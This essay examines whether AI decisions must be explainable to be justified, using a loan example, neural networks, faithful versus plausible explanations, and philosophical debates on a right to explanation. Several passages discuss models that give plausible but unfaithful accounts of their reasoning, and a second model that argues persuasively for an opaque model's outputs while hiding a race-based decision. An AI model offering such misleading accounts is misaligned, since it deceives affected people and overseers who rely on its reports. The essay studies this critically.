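# Explainability as a criterion for justified AI decisions, and which AI methods meet it

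## What it means for an AI method to explain a decision

Explainability in artificial intelligence (AI) is the extent to which people can get an account of why a system produced a particular output. Researchers were already working on it in the 1970s for expert systems, programs that applied rules written by human specialists, because the rules had become too complex for users to follow easily. Interest revived around 2016. In *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability*, Beaudouin, Bloch and colleagues (2020) attributed the revival to developers' need for tools to explain the results of their own neural networks, the European Union's new data protection law, and industrial firms' desire to use AI in safety-critical systems. Many ethical codes and laws now require that someone be able to explain an AI decision about a loan, a job or a patient. Whether that requirement is reasonable,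 and which AI methods can meet it, depends on what counts as an explanation, and people use the word in several senses.

### One refused loan

Suppose a lender scores applicants with this formula, counting income and debt in thousands:

score = 2 × income − 3 × debt − 10 × missed payments

The lender approves anyone who scores 20 or more. Ana has an income of 30, a debt of 12 and one missed payment. Her score is 60 − 36 − 10 = 14, so the lender refuses her.

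The formula is a model, a rule that turns facts about a case into an output. Income, debt and missed payments are its features, the facts that go in. Its weights, or parameters, are 2, −3 and −10. Ana is the affected person because the decision is about her and she took no part in making it.

She might first want to know which facts about her led to the refusal. An answer to that is an explanation of the result. She fell six points short, and any one of three changes would have closed the gap:

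| Single change | New score | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income of 33 instead of 30 | 66 − 36 − 10 = 20 | Approved |
| Debt of 10 instead of 12 | 60 − 30 − 10 = 20 | Approved |
| No missed payment | 60 − 36 − 0 = 24 | Approved |

Each row is a counterfactual explanation, which states a change in the inputs that would have changed the output. The form comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which gives the example of an applicant who earns £30,000 and would have got the loan with an income of £45,000.

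Ana's question has more than one correct answer. Debt took the most points off her score, 36. The missed payment took off only 10, but she would have got the loan without it. Psychologists and philosophers have found that people rarely want the full list of causes. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2018) summarises their work, which shows that people ask why one thing happened instead of another and expect someone to have picked out one or two causes from many. A letter that mentioned only the missed payment would therefore be true, but it would also reflect the writer's choice of which cause to mention.

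Ana might instead ask how the lender's method gets from her details to a verdict. An explanation of the process describes those steps: multiply each feature by its weight, add the results, and compare the total with 20. Because the formula is so short, this description contains almost everything needed to explain the result, except the values in Ana's file. If the lender has recorded a missed payment that never happened, she can't find the mistake by studying the formula. She needs to know that the lender entered a 1 instead of a 0.

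The opposite case, a result explained without the process, is more common in practice. A clerk who has never seen the formula could re-enter Ana's application with a debt of 10 and see it approved instead of refused. *Accountability of AI Under the Law* (Doshi-Velez, Kortz and colleagues, 2017) bases its whole proposal on this possibility. It defines an explanation as a description of the process that led from particular inputs to a particular conclusion, but the content it requires concerns the result, not the steps of the method. An explanation should answer at least one of three questions: what the main factors were, whether changing a certain factor would have changed the decision, and why two similar cases came out differently. An investigator can answer these by varying the inputs and does not need to see the internal steps, just as a court does not need to see the signals in a witness's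 neurons.

Neither kind of explanation settles whether a missed payment *ought* to lower a score by ten points. That is a question about normative reasons, which are the considerations that count in favour of a decision whether or not they motivated anyone.

A separate distinction is between explaining one decision and explaining the whole model. Take a second applicant, Ben, with an income of 15, a debt of 4 and no missed payments. He scores 30 − 12 = 18, and the lender refuses him too. Ana's explanation doesn't apply to him because he has no missed payments, but an income of 16 would have got him the loan. Researchers call an explanation of one case a local explanation, and it can differ for every applicant. A global explanation describes the whole model and has to hold for all of them, as does "One missed payment lowers the score as much as losing 5,000 of income". For more complicated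 models, a global explanation is often a simpler stand-in. *Fairwashing* (2019), a paper on misleading explanations, describes fitting a simple model that imitates the complicated one across all cases. A local stand-in imitates it only for cases similar to the one being explained.

The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), uses similar words differently. It divides explanations into "process-based" and "outcome-based". In the ICO's *What goes into an explanation?*, a process-based explanation shows that the organisation followed good governance when it designed and used the system: who was responsible, how staff checked the data, and what they did about bias. An outcome-based explanation includes how the model turns inputs into outputs. Ana's multiplication and addition would therefore be part of an outcome-based explanation for the ICO, although they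 explain the process in the sense above. The ICO's wording may change, because the Data (Use and Access) Act, which received Royal Assent in June 2025, has prompted a review of *Explaining decisions made with AI*, the larger guidance on the subject from the ICO and The Alan Turing Institute.

### The same refusal from a neural network

Somebody chose the weights in the example by hand, but in machine learning they come from training. A developer collects past cases with known outcomes, say ten thousand old loans and whether each borrower repaid, and a program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model's predictions fit those outcomes better. The developer then measures the model against set criteria, such as how many good borrowers it would turn away, and refines it until its performance is satisfactory.

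Training can produce a formula much like the lender's. The American credit-scoring company FICO trains its models with logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) notes that FICO gave interpretability as a reason for this choice.

Training can also produce a neural network, which consists of many units arranged in layers. Each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs, roughly as the lender's formula does, then applies a simple adjustment, such as replacing a negative total with zero. Each layer passes its results to the next, and training may set millions of weights.

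Now suppose the lender replaces the formula with a neural network, feeds it the same three facts about Ana, and gets the same refusal. Her debt now enters the calculation through many weights instead of one, and its effect may depend on her income and her missed payment. Nobody can read off from the weights that debt lowered her score by 36 points, or that owing two thousand less would have been enough for approval.

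With the network, the lender can still use the clerk's method of entering an income of 33 and seeing the result. But a successful trial shows only that 33 is enough with the other two facts unchanged. Under the formula, the positive weight on income guarantees that if 33 is enough, so is 34 or 50. And if Ana's debt rises to 13 while her income rises to 33, she can use the formula to calculate that she would fail again (66 − 39 − 10 = 17).

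*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes an imaginary 32-year-old loan applicant with $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and tells her that $14,000 would have been enough. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Her plan assumes that having more than $14,000 would not hurt her application, and that the advice will still hold when she is two years older. Both assumptions are true for some models and false for others. The paper illustrates the second case with a random forest, a model that combines the outputs of many decision trees, in which moving further in the recommended direction turns the approval back into a refusal. The bank's statement about $14,000 is correct in either case, so the applicant cannot tell from that statement alone which kind of model she is dealing with.

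The lender's formula is an interpretable model, which means a suitably informed person can follow its workings. The network is an opaque model, whose workings people cannot follow even with full access to it. Someone could print out every multiplication that led to Ana's refusal and still not understand any better why she was refused. For opaque models, people mostly rely on post hoc explanations, which they get after the output by running a second procedure or making a further request to the model. These include feature attributions, which give each input a number for its share in the output, and counterfactuals.

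The size of a formula or network affects whether it is interpretable. Lipton's test is whether a person could step through every calculation in a reasonable time. A weighted sum of five thousand features fails this test, but a very small network might pass. Interpretability also depends on who is looking, and the glossary of *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) defines *opaque* relative to the developer, the specialist or the lay user. Even a short formula can mislead someone who reads its weights one at a time. In Lipton's example, the weight on vaccination in a model of flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Similarly, if the lender's weight of −3 for debt was learned in training, it is right only alongside the other two features, and a model that left out missed payments might give debt a different weight.

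### Openness, accuracy and disputed words

Publishing a model does not explain it. In October 2026 the French company Mistral released the weights of Mistral Large 4, a model with a trillion parameters. Anyone can download the weights, but nobody can learn why the model gave a certain answer by reading them. Conversely, a lender can keep its formula secret and still give Ana all three rows of the table. Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) separates three sources of opacity that people tend to confuse: deliberate secrecy, the audience's lack of technical training, and the scale and character of machine learning itself. Disclosure removes the first, and a programming course might remove the second. Only the third makes a model opaque in the sense used here.

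Explainability is also separate from accuracy. Nothing in Ana's case shows that people who score 14 default more often than people who score 20. The lender may have made up the weights, and her refusal would still be just as easy to explain. A network that predicted repayment far better would still be opaque. The US standards agency NIST makes both points in *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), which says that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate and lists "accurate but opaque" systems among undesirable outcomes.

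Researchers have disagreed for a decade about what "interpretability" and "explainability" mean. Lipton complained in 2016 that "interpretability" had no agreed meaning, and Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, still finds that some authors separate it from explainability while others treat the two as one. Of the 15 practitioners and academics interviewed for *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), 7 thought the words were interchangeable. Miller uses them as synonyms, and so do Beaudouin and colleagues. For NIST, transparency answers "what happened", explainability answers "how" and interpretability answers "why". Gyevnar, Ferguson and Schafer (2023), in *Bridging the Transparency Gap*, call a model interpretable if it is simple enough for a skilled user to follow, and explainable if its outputs come with an automatically generated explanation. By their definitions, the lender's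 formula is interpretable but not explainable until somebody adds a program that writes Ana a letter explaining the decision.

These disagreements are mostly harmless as long as each word keeps one meaning. From here on, a model is "interpretable" if a suitably informed person can follow its own workings. "Explainable" is broader and applies wherever someone can explain the result or the process, by whatever means. "Transparent" is the most ambiguous of the three. Lipton uses it to mean roughly what "interpretable" means here, while Beaudouin and colleagues point out that it can simply mean making information available as it is, for which "open" is a clearer word.

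### Faithful and plausible explanations

Suppose the lender with the neural network wants to send proper letters. It trains a second model to imitate a few thousand letters that its loan officers wrote. Ana receives a courteous paragraph saying that her debt was too high for her income. The explanation sounds right, and a loan officer would have said the same, but nothing in the second model's training tied its letters to the calculation that produced the refusal.

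*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) uses a text generator of this kind to separate two properties. An explanation is plausible if it sounds right to people, and faithful if it reports what actually produced the output. Ana's letter is plausible, but we can't tell whether it is faithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. If the network had also received the time of day of each application and had turned Ana down largely because she applied at 3 a.m., a faithful letter would sound absurd, but she would have good reason to prefer it to the courteous one.

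Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's real reasoning. They suggest that an explanation that is plausible but unfaithful to that reasoning may be the worst case in this situation, because the judge will act on it.

Asking people to rate an explanation does not test its faithfulness, because people who need the explanation do not understand the model well enough to check it. They can only report how convincing they find it. An explanation can also help people make better decisions without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights, and so make better decisions, even though the highlights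 have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

They are also suspicious of models described as interpretable, and think that claim needs checking. They cite attention mechanisms, components of language models that researchers thought showed which words mattered, until later work cast doubt on this. The lender's formula passes this check easily because the explanation and the calculation are the same sum, but few models used in practice are that small.

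For larger models, Jacovi and Goldberg think perfect faithfulness cannot be achieved, since any explanation shorter than the model leaves something out. They would rather ask how faithful an explanation is, and for which cases. The letter-writing model's explanations might be faithful for applicants with very large debts and unfaithful for people like Ana. The lender can get some evidence on her case without understanding the network by setting her debt to zero, leaving the rest of her file unchanged, and running the application again. If the network's score does not change, that is strong evidence against the letter's explanation, even if it sounded reasonable.

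## Explaining a decision and justifying it

Ana could learn how the formula produced her score of 14 and still think the lender was wrong to refuse her. An explanation describes how a decision came about, while a justification gives reasons that make it acceptable. To justify its decision, the lender would have to defend refusing someone with Ana's record. *Explainability and justification of automatic-decision making* (Tajouri, Meinard and colleagues, 2026) builds a framework for automated decisions on this distinction. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) summarizes an earlier argument by Henin and Le Métayer that explainability is not enough to make an algorithmic decision system legitimate. In their view, the key requirements are that people can justify the system's decisions and that those affected can contest them.

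Much of the case for explainable AI rests on the belief that nobody can justify a decision without first explaining it. The argument has three premises:

1. A decision that seriously affects someone must be justifiable.
2. Justifying a decision requires the reasons that actually led to it.
3. Only a method that can explain itself supplies those reasons.

Nobody should therefore make serious decisions with a method whose decisions cannot be explained. The lender may use its formula, because the sum that produced Ana's refusal also shows what counted against her. It should not use the neural network unless someone finds a way to identify the actual reasons for the network's decisions.

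Few people dispute that serious decisions must be justifiable, although they may disagree about which decisions are serious enough. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, see no sense in justifying every automated trade on a financial market. They think a patient might have a right to a justification when a hospital refuses her scarce treatment. For cases in between, they suggest people could apply for one. AI methods differ in whether they can supply the actual reasons for a decision, which is a technical question. The philosophical dispute is about whether a justification needs those reasons. If it doesn't, the argument for requiring explainability fails, and a model that nobody will ever understand could still make justified decisions.

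### Explicability as a fifth principle

The demand for explanation became a principle of AI ethics in 2018, when the philosopher Luciano Floridi and colleagues reviewed six declarations containing 47 principles in total. They thought five principles could cover them all. Four came from medical ethics, where Beauchamp and Childress had set them out in 1979: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy, and justice. Floridi and colleagues called the fifth "explicability", which covers both how a system works and who is responsible for the way it works. They argued that people need explicability to apply the other four. Nobody can tell whether a system does good or harm without understanding what it does, and holding someone accountable for a bad outcome requires some idea of why it happened. In 2019 the European Commission's expert group on AI made explicability one of the four principles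 in its guidelines.

Critics replied that the original four principles already contain everything useful in the fifth. Respect for autonomy requires doctors to give patients the information they need for informed consent. Avoiding harm requires people to check what their tools are doing, and justice requires that patients can appeal. According to these critics, a moral principle states something worth pursuing for its own sake, while explainability is only knowledge that people sometimes need to act well. A model that nobody can explain could still wrong no one. Defenders of explicability answer that Beauchamp and Childress placed the four medical principles midway between moral theory and the decisions doctors face, so a principle that helps people apply the others can reasonably join the list.

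Whether explainability counts as a principle makes little practical difference. Both sides value it for what it makes possible, and if people could get the same benefits without it, calling it a principle would not make it any more necessary.

### Reasons that move and reasons that justify

Babic and colleagues think people can get those benefits without explanation, and they start from the distinction between motivating and normative reasons in the philosophy of action. John suspects that he has caught a blood-borne disease. When a donation van visits his university, he gives blood because he knows that the blood service will test it and tell him the result. He could have asked his doctor for a test, but he couldn't be bothered. His wish to find out is his motivating reason, the consideration that moved him, and it explains what he did. It does not justify what he did, because the doctor's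 test would have told him just as much without putting anyone else at risk. The risk to others is a normative reason, one that counts against donating even though it did not stop him.

A decision can have good normative reasons even when its motive is doubtful. Babic and colleagues describe an American appeal judge who, when reviewing a trial judge's decision, may suspect that he favours the police because he is a former prosecutor. Her job is to assess whether the reasons in his written opinion are sound, without trying to find out what really moved him. Babic and colleagues would have people judge an opaque model's output in the same way, by asking whether good reasons support it, regardless of what caused it.

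The comparison with appeal courts supports them less than it first appears to. In a footnote, they accept that evidence of a bribe would be relevant. A bribe doesn't make the reasons in the written opinion any worse, so if it is relevant, the judge's motive must sometimes matter. American courts are also wary of justifications that arrive late. Brandes cites Supreme Court rulings that limit review of a government agency's action to the grounds the agency gave when it acted. The agency may later elaborate on its original reason but may not add new ones, which the Court distrusts as "post hoc rationalization". Under these rulings, a good argument for the result isn't enough if the agency offers it only afterwards, though nobody has to read officials' minds. If the same standard applied to lenders, one that refused Ana in March could not defend the refusal with a reason it first thought of in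 June, after she had complained, however good that reason was.

Babic and colleagues also use two imagined transplant systems to argue that explanation is neither necessary nor sufficient for justifying a decision. In one, an algorithm ranks 100 patients who need a kidney. Fifty are Black, aged 21 to 30 and in good health, and fifty are White, aged 51 to 60 and in poor health. The White patients take the first fifty places, and Tom, who is Black, is number 57. To judge Tom's place, Babic and colleagues would look at how much he needs a kidney, how likely the transplant is to succeed and how many good years it would give him compared with the others. They might add a rule that race should never be considered. Even without knowing how the algorithm works, we can see that this ranking is very hard to defend.

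The other algorithm is simple and weighs all the proper factors correctly, but it also lowers a patient's chances by a tenth if the patient drives a red sports car. Everyone can understand this algorithm, and understanding it would make them stop trusting it.

The sports car example shows that a complete and faithful explanation can still reveal a bad reason, but it also shows why people want explanations. The algorithm placed a few owners of red sports cars slightly too low in the queue. Someone who could read the algorithm would see this at once, but they would have little chance of noticing it from the finished queue alone.

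Tom's case is less convincing. Babic and colleagues grant that if coin flips had produced his queue, one could defend the result as the product of a neutral procedure. They doubt that this would be good enough for kidneys in ordinary circumstances, though it might be for vaccines in an emergency. Suppose that in such an emergency two hospitals produce identical lists, one by flipping coins and the other with an algorithm that sorts people by race. Only the first list is defensible, even though the two differ only in how they were produced. The rule that race should never enter into the calculation is also about the process, so a list of good reasons for putting Tom at number 57 would not show whether the algorithm had followed it.

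Whether a justification has to give the actual reasons for a decision depends on the standard the decision has to meet. If the standard concerns the outcome, such as giving kidneys to the patients who will gain most from them, people can check whether the order of the queue meets it without knowing how the algorithm works. But if the standard forbids deciding on a certain ground, they have to find out whether that ground influenced the decision.

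### A machine that argues for its outputs

Babic and colleagues want people to write the justifications. They doubt that a machine could write them, because facts about what people prefer do not determine what is right. Slavery, for example, would be wrong even if a whole population approved of it.

Some who put justification ahead of explanation also imagine automating the justification. In their system, called Justifiable AI, an opaque model recommends a decision, and then a second model, trained on moral philosophy and other relevant material, writes an argument that the recommendation is correct. The argument does not have to mention anything that influenced the first model.

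The main example is a patient called Dave, who has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but they would also cause mouth ulcers and take away his appetite. Dave comes from a culture centred on food and sees little point in living if he can't enjoy it with his community. His doctor, Susan, overlooks this and leans towards chemotherapy. The AI recommends palliative care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity, which happens to correlate with the reasons palliative care is right for him. If Dave received a faithful explanation, he would learn that his ethnicity had counted, and he might reject good advice because of it. From a justification, Susan would learn how much food matters to Dave and realise what she had missed. Models often rely on proxies, which correlate with the relevant facts but aren't relevant themselves. People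 given an explanation may therefore learn which proxy the model used without learning what it stands for.

An obvious worry is that the second model will produce an argument even for a bad recommendation, and that people will believe it. The proposal's defenders reply that bogus arguments may mislead people, but this doesn't weaken genuine ones. They add that developers should make the first model as reliable as they can, so that the second has fewer mistakes to defend. They also argue that people find faults in other people's arguments more easily than in their own, which is why journals use peer review. Any argument for a wrong decision must contain a false claim or a faulty step, so an expert has a chance of catching it.

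The defenders' own example of a bank loan weakens that last reply. Sam, who is Black and has a credit score of 680, applies for a loan. The bank's opaque model recommends refusal, and the second model's explanation is that his score is below 720. White applicants in similar circumstances are refused only if they score below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone. The letter giving Sam this explanation contains no false fact about him and no obviously faulty step. A banker who read such letters one at a time would probably agree with each of them, even though the decision about Sam was based on his race.

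The defenders answer that the bank should regularly audit its justifications and compare those for similar cases. This would expose what happened to Sam if there were enough similar cases and someone carried out the audit. Sam could not do it himself, since he sees only his own letter. And if the bank needs an audit to show that it treated Sam properly, the argument in his letter was not enough to justify refusing him.

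*The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) gives a further reason to be careful with machine-written arguments. It finds four purposes behind the legal practice of giving reasons: improving decisions, helping people challenge them, respecting the people involved as autonomous agents, and strengthening the decision-maker's authority. Giving reasons improves decisions through a psychological effect, because a judge who knows that she will have to write down her reasons tends to decide more carefully. This effect does not occur in a model. The paper concludes that the explanations AI systems give to ordinary users do well only at strengthening authority. Its criticism is of explanations, but it seems to apply even more strongly to a program whose only task is to defend another program's recommendations.

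### Why a decision-maker may need the actual reasons

Someone who has to act on a model's recommendation is in a different position from an appeal judge. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) imagine a personnel manager called Herbert who has to fill an important post. He has put April, a Black woman, among his top three candidates because she has relevant experience and excellent grades from Yale, and speaks a useful foreign language. The company's AI system leaves her out of its top three. A trustworthy body has accredited the system, but Herbert knows that such systems can have hidden biases.

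The system may be biased against April, or it may have detected something that Herbert missed, for instance that applicants with her combination of strengths tend to leave quickly for better jobs. If he can't find out which, keeping her and dropping her are equally arbitrary. Baum and colleagues conclude that if the system is biased and Herbert follows it, he is not morally responsible for the discrimination, because he knows that he is rejecting April but is in no position to know that he is discriminating against her. The company then has nobody to hold responsible for the discrimination, even though it put a human in charge.

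According to Baum and colleagues, Herbert needs a reason explanation, an account of the considerations that actually led the system to its recommendation. They call these considerations the system's motivating reasons, meaning information that played a certain part in producing the output, and don't claim that the system is aware of anything. An account that mentioned only good reasons would be less useful to Herbert, because the system may have made a mistake that he needs to see. If the reason given is that April has less experience than the others, he can check her file. If the reasons given are her old university, her hobbies and her postcode, he may notice that together they suggest her race.

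Herbert also needs to know what part each consideration played. In a variation on the case, April got into Yale because her mother bribed the university. Herbert might learn from a counterfactual explanation that the system would have recommended her if there had been no bribe. He still wouldn't know whether the system treated the bribe as evidence of bad character or only stopped counting the Yale degree in her favour. He might accept one of these reasons and reject the other.

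Justifiable AI would serve Herbert badly if the system were biased. The second model would generate the best case against April, and because Herbert's own reasons were inconclusive, that case might well persuade him to abandon a correct judgement. In Dave's case, however, the recommendation was right and the doctor had overlooked something. Neither Herbert nor Susan knows in advance which situation they are in. The system's actual reasons would help Herbert more, while a good argument would help Susan more, so ideally a decision-maker would have both and know which was which.

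It may not be possible to get a reason explanation from an opaque model. Baum and colleagues admit that a neural network may contain nothing that resembles reasoning, or that its reasoning may be too complicated for people to grasp. They suggest taking the reasons from a simple local approximation of the network. Babic and colleagues reject this kind of substitute. The simple model gives the same answer as the network in Ana's case, but that does not show that it gets there for the same reasons. However, Babic and colleagues favour using a simple model for critical decisions where one can do the job. The two groups therefore disagree less than their slogans suggest, and much of their disagreement is about what people can learn about a network after the fact.

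### An algorithm that measured the wrong thing

Knowing how an algorithm reaches its decisions can help in judging whether they are justified, but it doesn't settle the question, as a widely used American health care algorithm shows. Health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that give extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues examined one such score at a large academic hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The hospital automatically identified patients for its programme if they scored above the 97th percentile.

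At that threshold, Black patients averaged 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same score. They made up 17.7% of the patients above it. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the threshold. This raised the share of Black patients selected to 46.5%.

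The developers had left race out of the inputs, but they had trained the algorithm to predict the cost of a patient's care in the following year. It predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients' care cost $5,147 and White patients' care cost $4,995. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, because unequal access to care meant that the health system spent less on them. An algorithm that predicted spending accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were.

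An explanation of one patient's score would probably not have revealed any of this, because it would have listed things like diagnoses, medication and past costs, all of which would have looked reasonable. Obermeyer and colleagues found the disparity by comparing scores with health records, and they could trace it to its source because they knew what the algorithm predicted. Doctors using the score had not corrected the problem. They could consider anyone above the 55th percentile for the programme, and 19.2% of the patients who ended up in it were Black. That share would have been 18.3% if patients had been picked at random from those with similar scores, and 26.9% if the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions had been picked from the same groups.

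Knowing that the algorithm predicted cost did not settle what it should have predicted. There was some reason to predict cost, since the programme existed partly to save money. Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new algorithms, one each to predict total cost, the avoidable costs of emergencies and hospital stays, and the number of active chronic conditions. They write that any of these could be justified as a measure of how much a patient would benefit. Yet the share of Black patients in the highest-risk group ranged from 14.1% with the algorithm that predicted total cost to 26.7% with the one that predicted chronic conditions.

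Cost is a bad proxy if places should go to the sickest patients. Defenders of Justifiable AI point out that it could be a fair one if places should go to those who will benefit most, depending on who those patients are. Choosing between illness and benefit means weighing normative reasons, and a complete description of the algorithm would not settle that choice. But describing the algorithm did show that someone had already chosen, in a way that disadvantaged Black patients.

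### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, an output can be fully justified even if nobody knows what led to it. In October 2026 an AI system from OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Many results in computer science had relied on this conjecture, which concerned a puzzle called 3-SAT. The task is to decide whether one set of true-or-false choices can satisfy every condition in a list, where each condition offers three ways to satisfy it. The hypothesis was that every method of solving the puzzle takes time that grows exponentially with its size. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that the refutation came with a proof in Lean, a language in which a program can check each step. Researchers posted simpler proofs within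 days.

Perhaps nobody will ever know why the model tried the ideas that worked, but this does not affect whether the result is true. The checker accepts a step only if it follows from earlier ones by fixed rules, so a proof that passes is valid whether it came from insight, luck or an absurd association in the training data. People still have to confirm that the Lean statement matches what mathematicians mean by the hypothesis. Once they have, the proof is all the justification the result needs, and the reasons that actually led to it are not required.

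A loan or parole decision has no single checker of this kind, though several things could check part of it. A program can verify that Ana missed a payment, that 60 − 36 − 10 is 14, and that the lender refused everyone else who scored below 20. Sam's bank would have failed that last check. But no program can verify that a missed payment *should* lower a score by ten points.

Later events can also be used to check some decisions, but not all. A lender that refuses Ana never learns whether she would have repaid, and a parole board that keeps a man in prison never learns whether he would have reoffended. A good record across many cases may support trust in a method, but it does not show whether refusing Ana was a mistake.

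A court or review panel comes closest to the checker's role because its members can weigh normative reasons, although, unlike two Lean checkers, they can disagree in good faith. The affected person also has to give them grounds for challenging the decision. Kolarova and Schmude (2025), in *Start Using Justifications When Explaining AI Systems to Decision Subjects*, argue that to contest a decision, people need both transparency about the system and the rationale for the decision.

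More fundamentally, a valid proof stays valid whatever else turns out to be true, while a good reason for refusing a loan can be outweighed by a better reason for granting it. Unless mathematics is inconsistent, a sound checker will never accept proofs of both a statement and its negation. But a competent writer could write equally respectable letters refusing Sam at 680 and approving him. When the normative reasons leave both outcomes open, something else has to determine the decision. In Sam's case it was his race, which a reader would not learn from either letter.

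## What affected people and the public are owed

Some laws already give people in Sam's position a right to an explanation. American lenders, for example, must give specific reasons when they refuse credit, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes. Philosophers disagree about whether people also have a moral right to an explanation, and about what the explanation would have to contain.

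### A right to know the rules

Much of this debate responds to Vredenburgh's *The Right to Explanation* (2022). One of her examples is IMPACT, a model that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009 to identify poorly performing teachers and used to help decide whom to fire. The model was complex and proprietary, and the dismissed teachers couldn't find anyone to tell them why they had lost their jobs. Sarah Bax, a maths teacher who had seen colleagues fired, asked how anyone could justify judging people by a measure they couldn't explain.

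Vredenburgh treats a right as a limit on what decision-makers may do. To show that one exists, she has to show that it protects an important and widespread interest that is under threat, that it does so better than the alternatives, and that it imposes no burden anyone could reasonably reject.

Vredenburgh bases a right to explanation on an interest she calls informed self-advocacy. It includes having a say in an institution's rules, planning one's life so as to satisfy them, and getting mistakes and unfair decisions put right. These depend on each other. There is little point in Ana spending a year paying off debt if the lender might then refuse her by mistake and she could do nothing about it. She thinks the interest is strong enough to support a right only in hierarchical institutions that people cannot realistically avoid, such as courts, welfare offices and many employers and lenders.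 The right applies whether or not these institutions use algorithms. Josef K., who is arrested and executed in Kafka's *The Trial* without ever learning the charge, has the same complaint against an ordinary bureaucracy.

Vredenburgh mostly has in mind explanations of rules. Ana would be entitled to know that missed payments lower her score, and to hear the lender's main reasons for that rule, perhaps that people who have missed payments default more often. She could then argue that the rule is unfair or that the lender has misapplied it. To help her plan, the lender should also tell her what generally leads people to repay their loans. Vredenburgh would not usually require the lender to disclose the reasons it acted on in Ana's case.

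Knowing the rule can be enough to expose a mistake. The Australian government used an algorithm to look for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. It spread each person's annual income evenly over every fortnight of the year. Someone who earned $26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second half, when she claimed benefits, would appear to have earned $1,000 every fortnight. Once campaigners had publicised this method, people could show that their debts were wrong without knowing anything else about how the system had handled their files.

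Evidence that something has gone wrong may not be enough for people to dispute a decision, though it is often easier to provide than an explanation. Vredenburgh discusses Kyle Behm, whom several employers turned down in 2012 and 2013 for low-skill service jobs he was qualified to do. The employers all used personality tests, and a friend told Behm that he had scored "red", the lowest result. He had bipolar disorder. His father, a retired lawyer, saw what the score might mean and filed a discrimination complaint, but most applicants don't have a lawyer for a father. Someone who hears that she lost a job because of her credit score probably won't know that employers take credit scores as a sign of trustworthiness, or that the sign is doubtful. If the employer had to give its reason for using credit scores, she could dispute it.

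### Who could provide it, and who could use it

Vredenburgh's hardest problem is the cost of giving people explanations they can both understand and use. An explanation simple enough for most people may leave out what they need, and only experts may follow one detailed enough to be useful. Writing a different explanation for each person would be very expensive. She therefore asks decision-makers for a high-level description of the rules, and wants affected people to have free expert help in using it. When Indiana tried to automate welfare decisions, people received notices accusing them of "failure to cooperate" and no longer had a caseworker who could tell them which signature was missing. An expert who sees many cases can also notice patterns, such as a hundred applicants like Behm who failed the same test.

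For a neural network, Vredenburgh suggests taking the rules from a simpler model whose outputs match the network's. She thinks this burdens decision-makers so little that they can't reasonably object. Babic and colleagues reject this kind of substitute, and Vredenburgh accepts that some of these rules will describe the network somewhat inaccurately. She would rule out opaque methods when the stakes are high, the decision harms people or concerns something they are entitled to, and they have no chance to learn how to comply. Since she treats credit as an entitlement, Ana's lender might have to stop using the network.

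Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that useful explanations will be available. Suppose a mortgage applicant learns that her short loan history counted against her. To judge whether this is fair, she needs to know why loan history matters. A long history may be a sign of responsible borrowing, or only of wealth. Taylor thinks that asking a complex model for its reasons is like asking a cloud why it rained. It may be impossible to find out even which facts affected the model's decision.

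That comparison is a stronger objection to Baum and colleagues, who wanted the system's own motivating reasons, than to Vredenburgh, who asks the lender for its reasons. Taylor points out that companies often keep their reasons secret, but that is hardly an argument against a right to explanation, which would end the secrecy. A harder case is a lender that never decided to count loan history and let training find whatever predicted repayment. Its honest answer would be that loan history improved the predictions, and the applicant still wouldn't know whether she was refused the mortgage for being irresponsible or for being poor.

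Taylor also thinks a right to explanation would force banks, hospitals and police forces to disclose far more than anyone ever demanded of bank managers. This raises the separate question of whether machines should meet a higher standard than people. She would rather judge automated systems by their outcomes, such as whether they favour the rich, though she admits it is unclear how well this would protect individuals' autonomy.

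Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, argue that in most cases an explanation would be superfluous, impossible to obtain, or not the best way to get what people want from it. They accept that sometimes only an explanation would catch an unjustified decision, but consider these cases too rare and scattered to support a right. Rarity seems a weak reason on its own. Wrongful convictions may also be rare, but few people think that is a reason to deny defendants an appeal. The argument is stronger if explaining every decision is very burdensome, or if something less burdensome would catch most of the same errors.

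Other critics doubt that affected people could use the information. Grote and Paulo argued in 2025 that interpreting an algorithmic explanation correctly takes statistical and specialist knowledge that laypeople usually lack. They would have independent institutions establish that a model is safe, as happens with medicines. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026), Huang and Grote summarise this objection and look for a way to keep individuals involved, examining what counterfactual explanations can do for the people who receive them.

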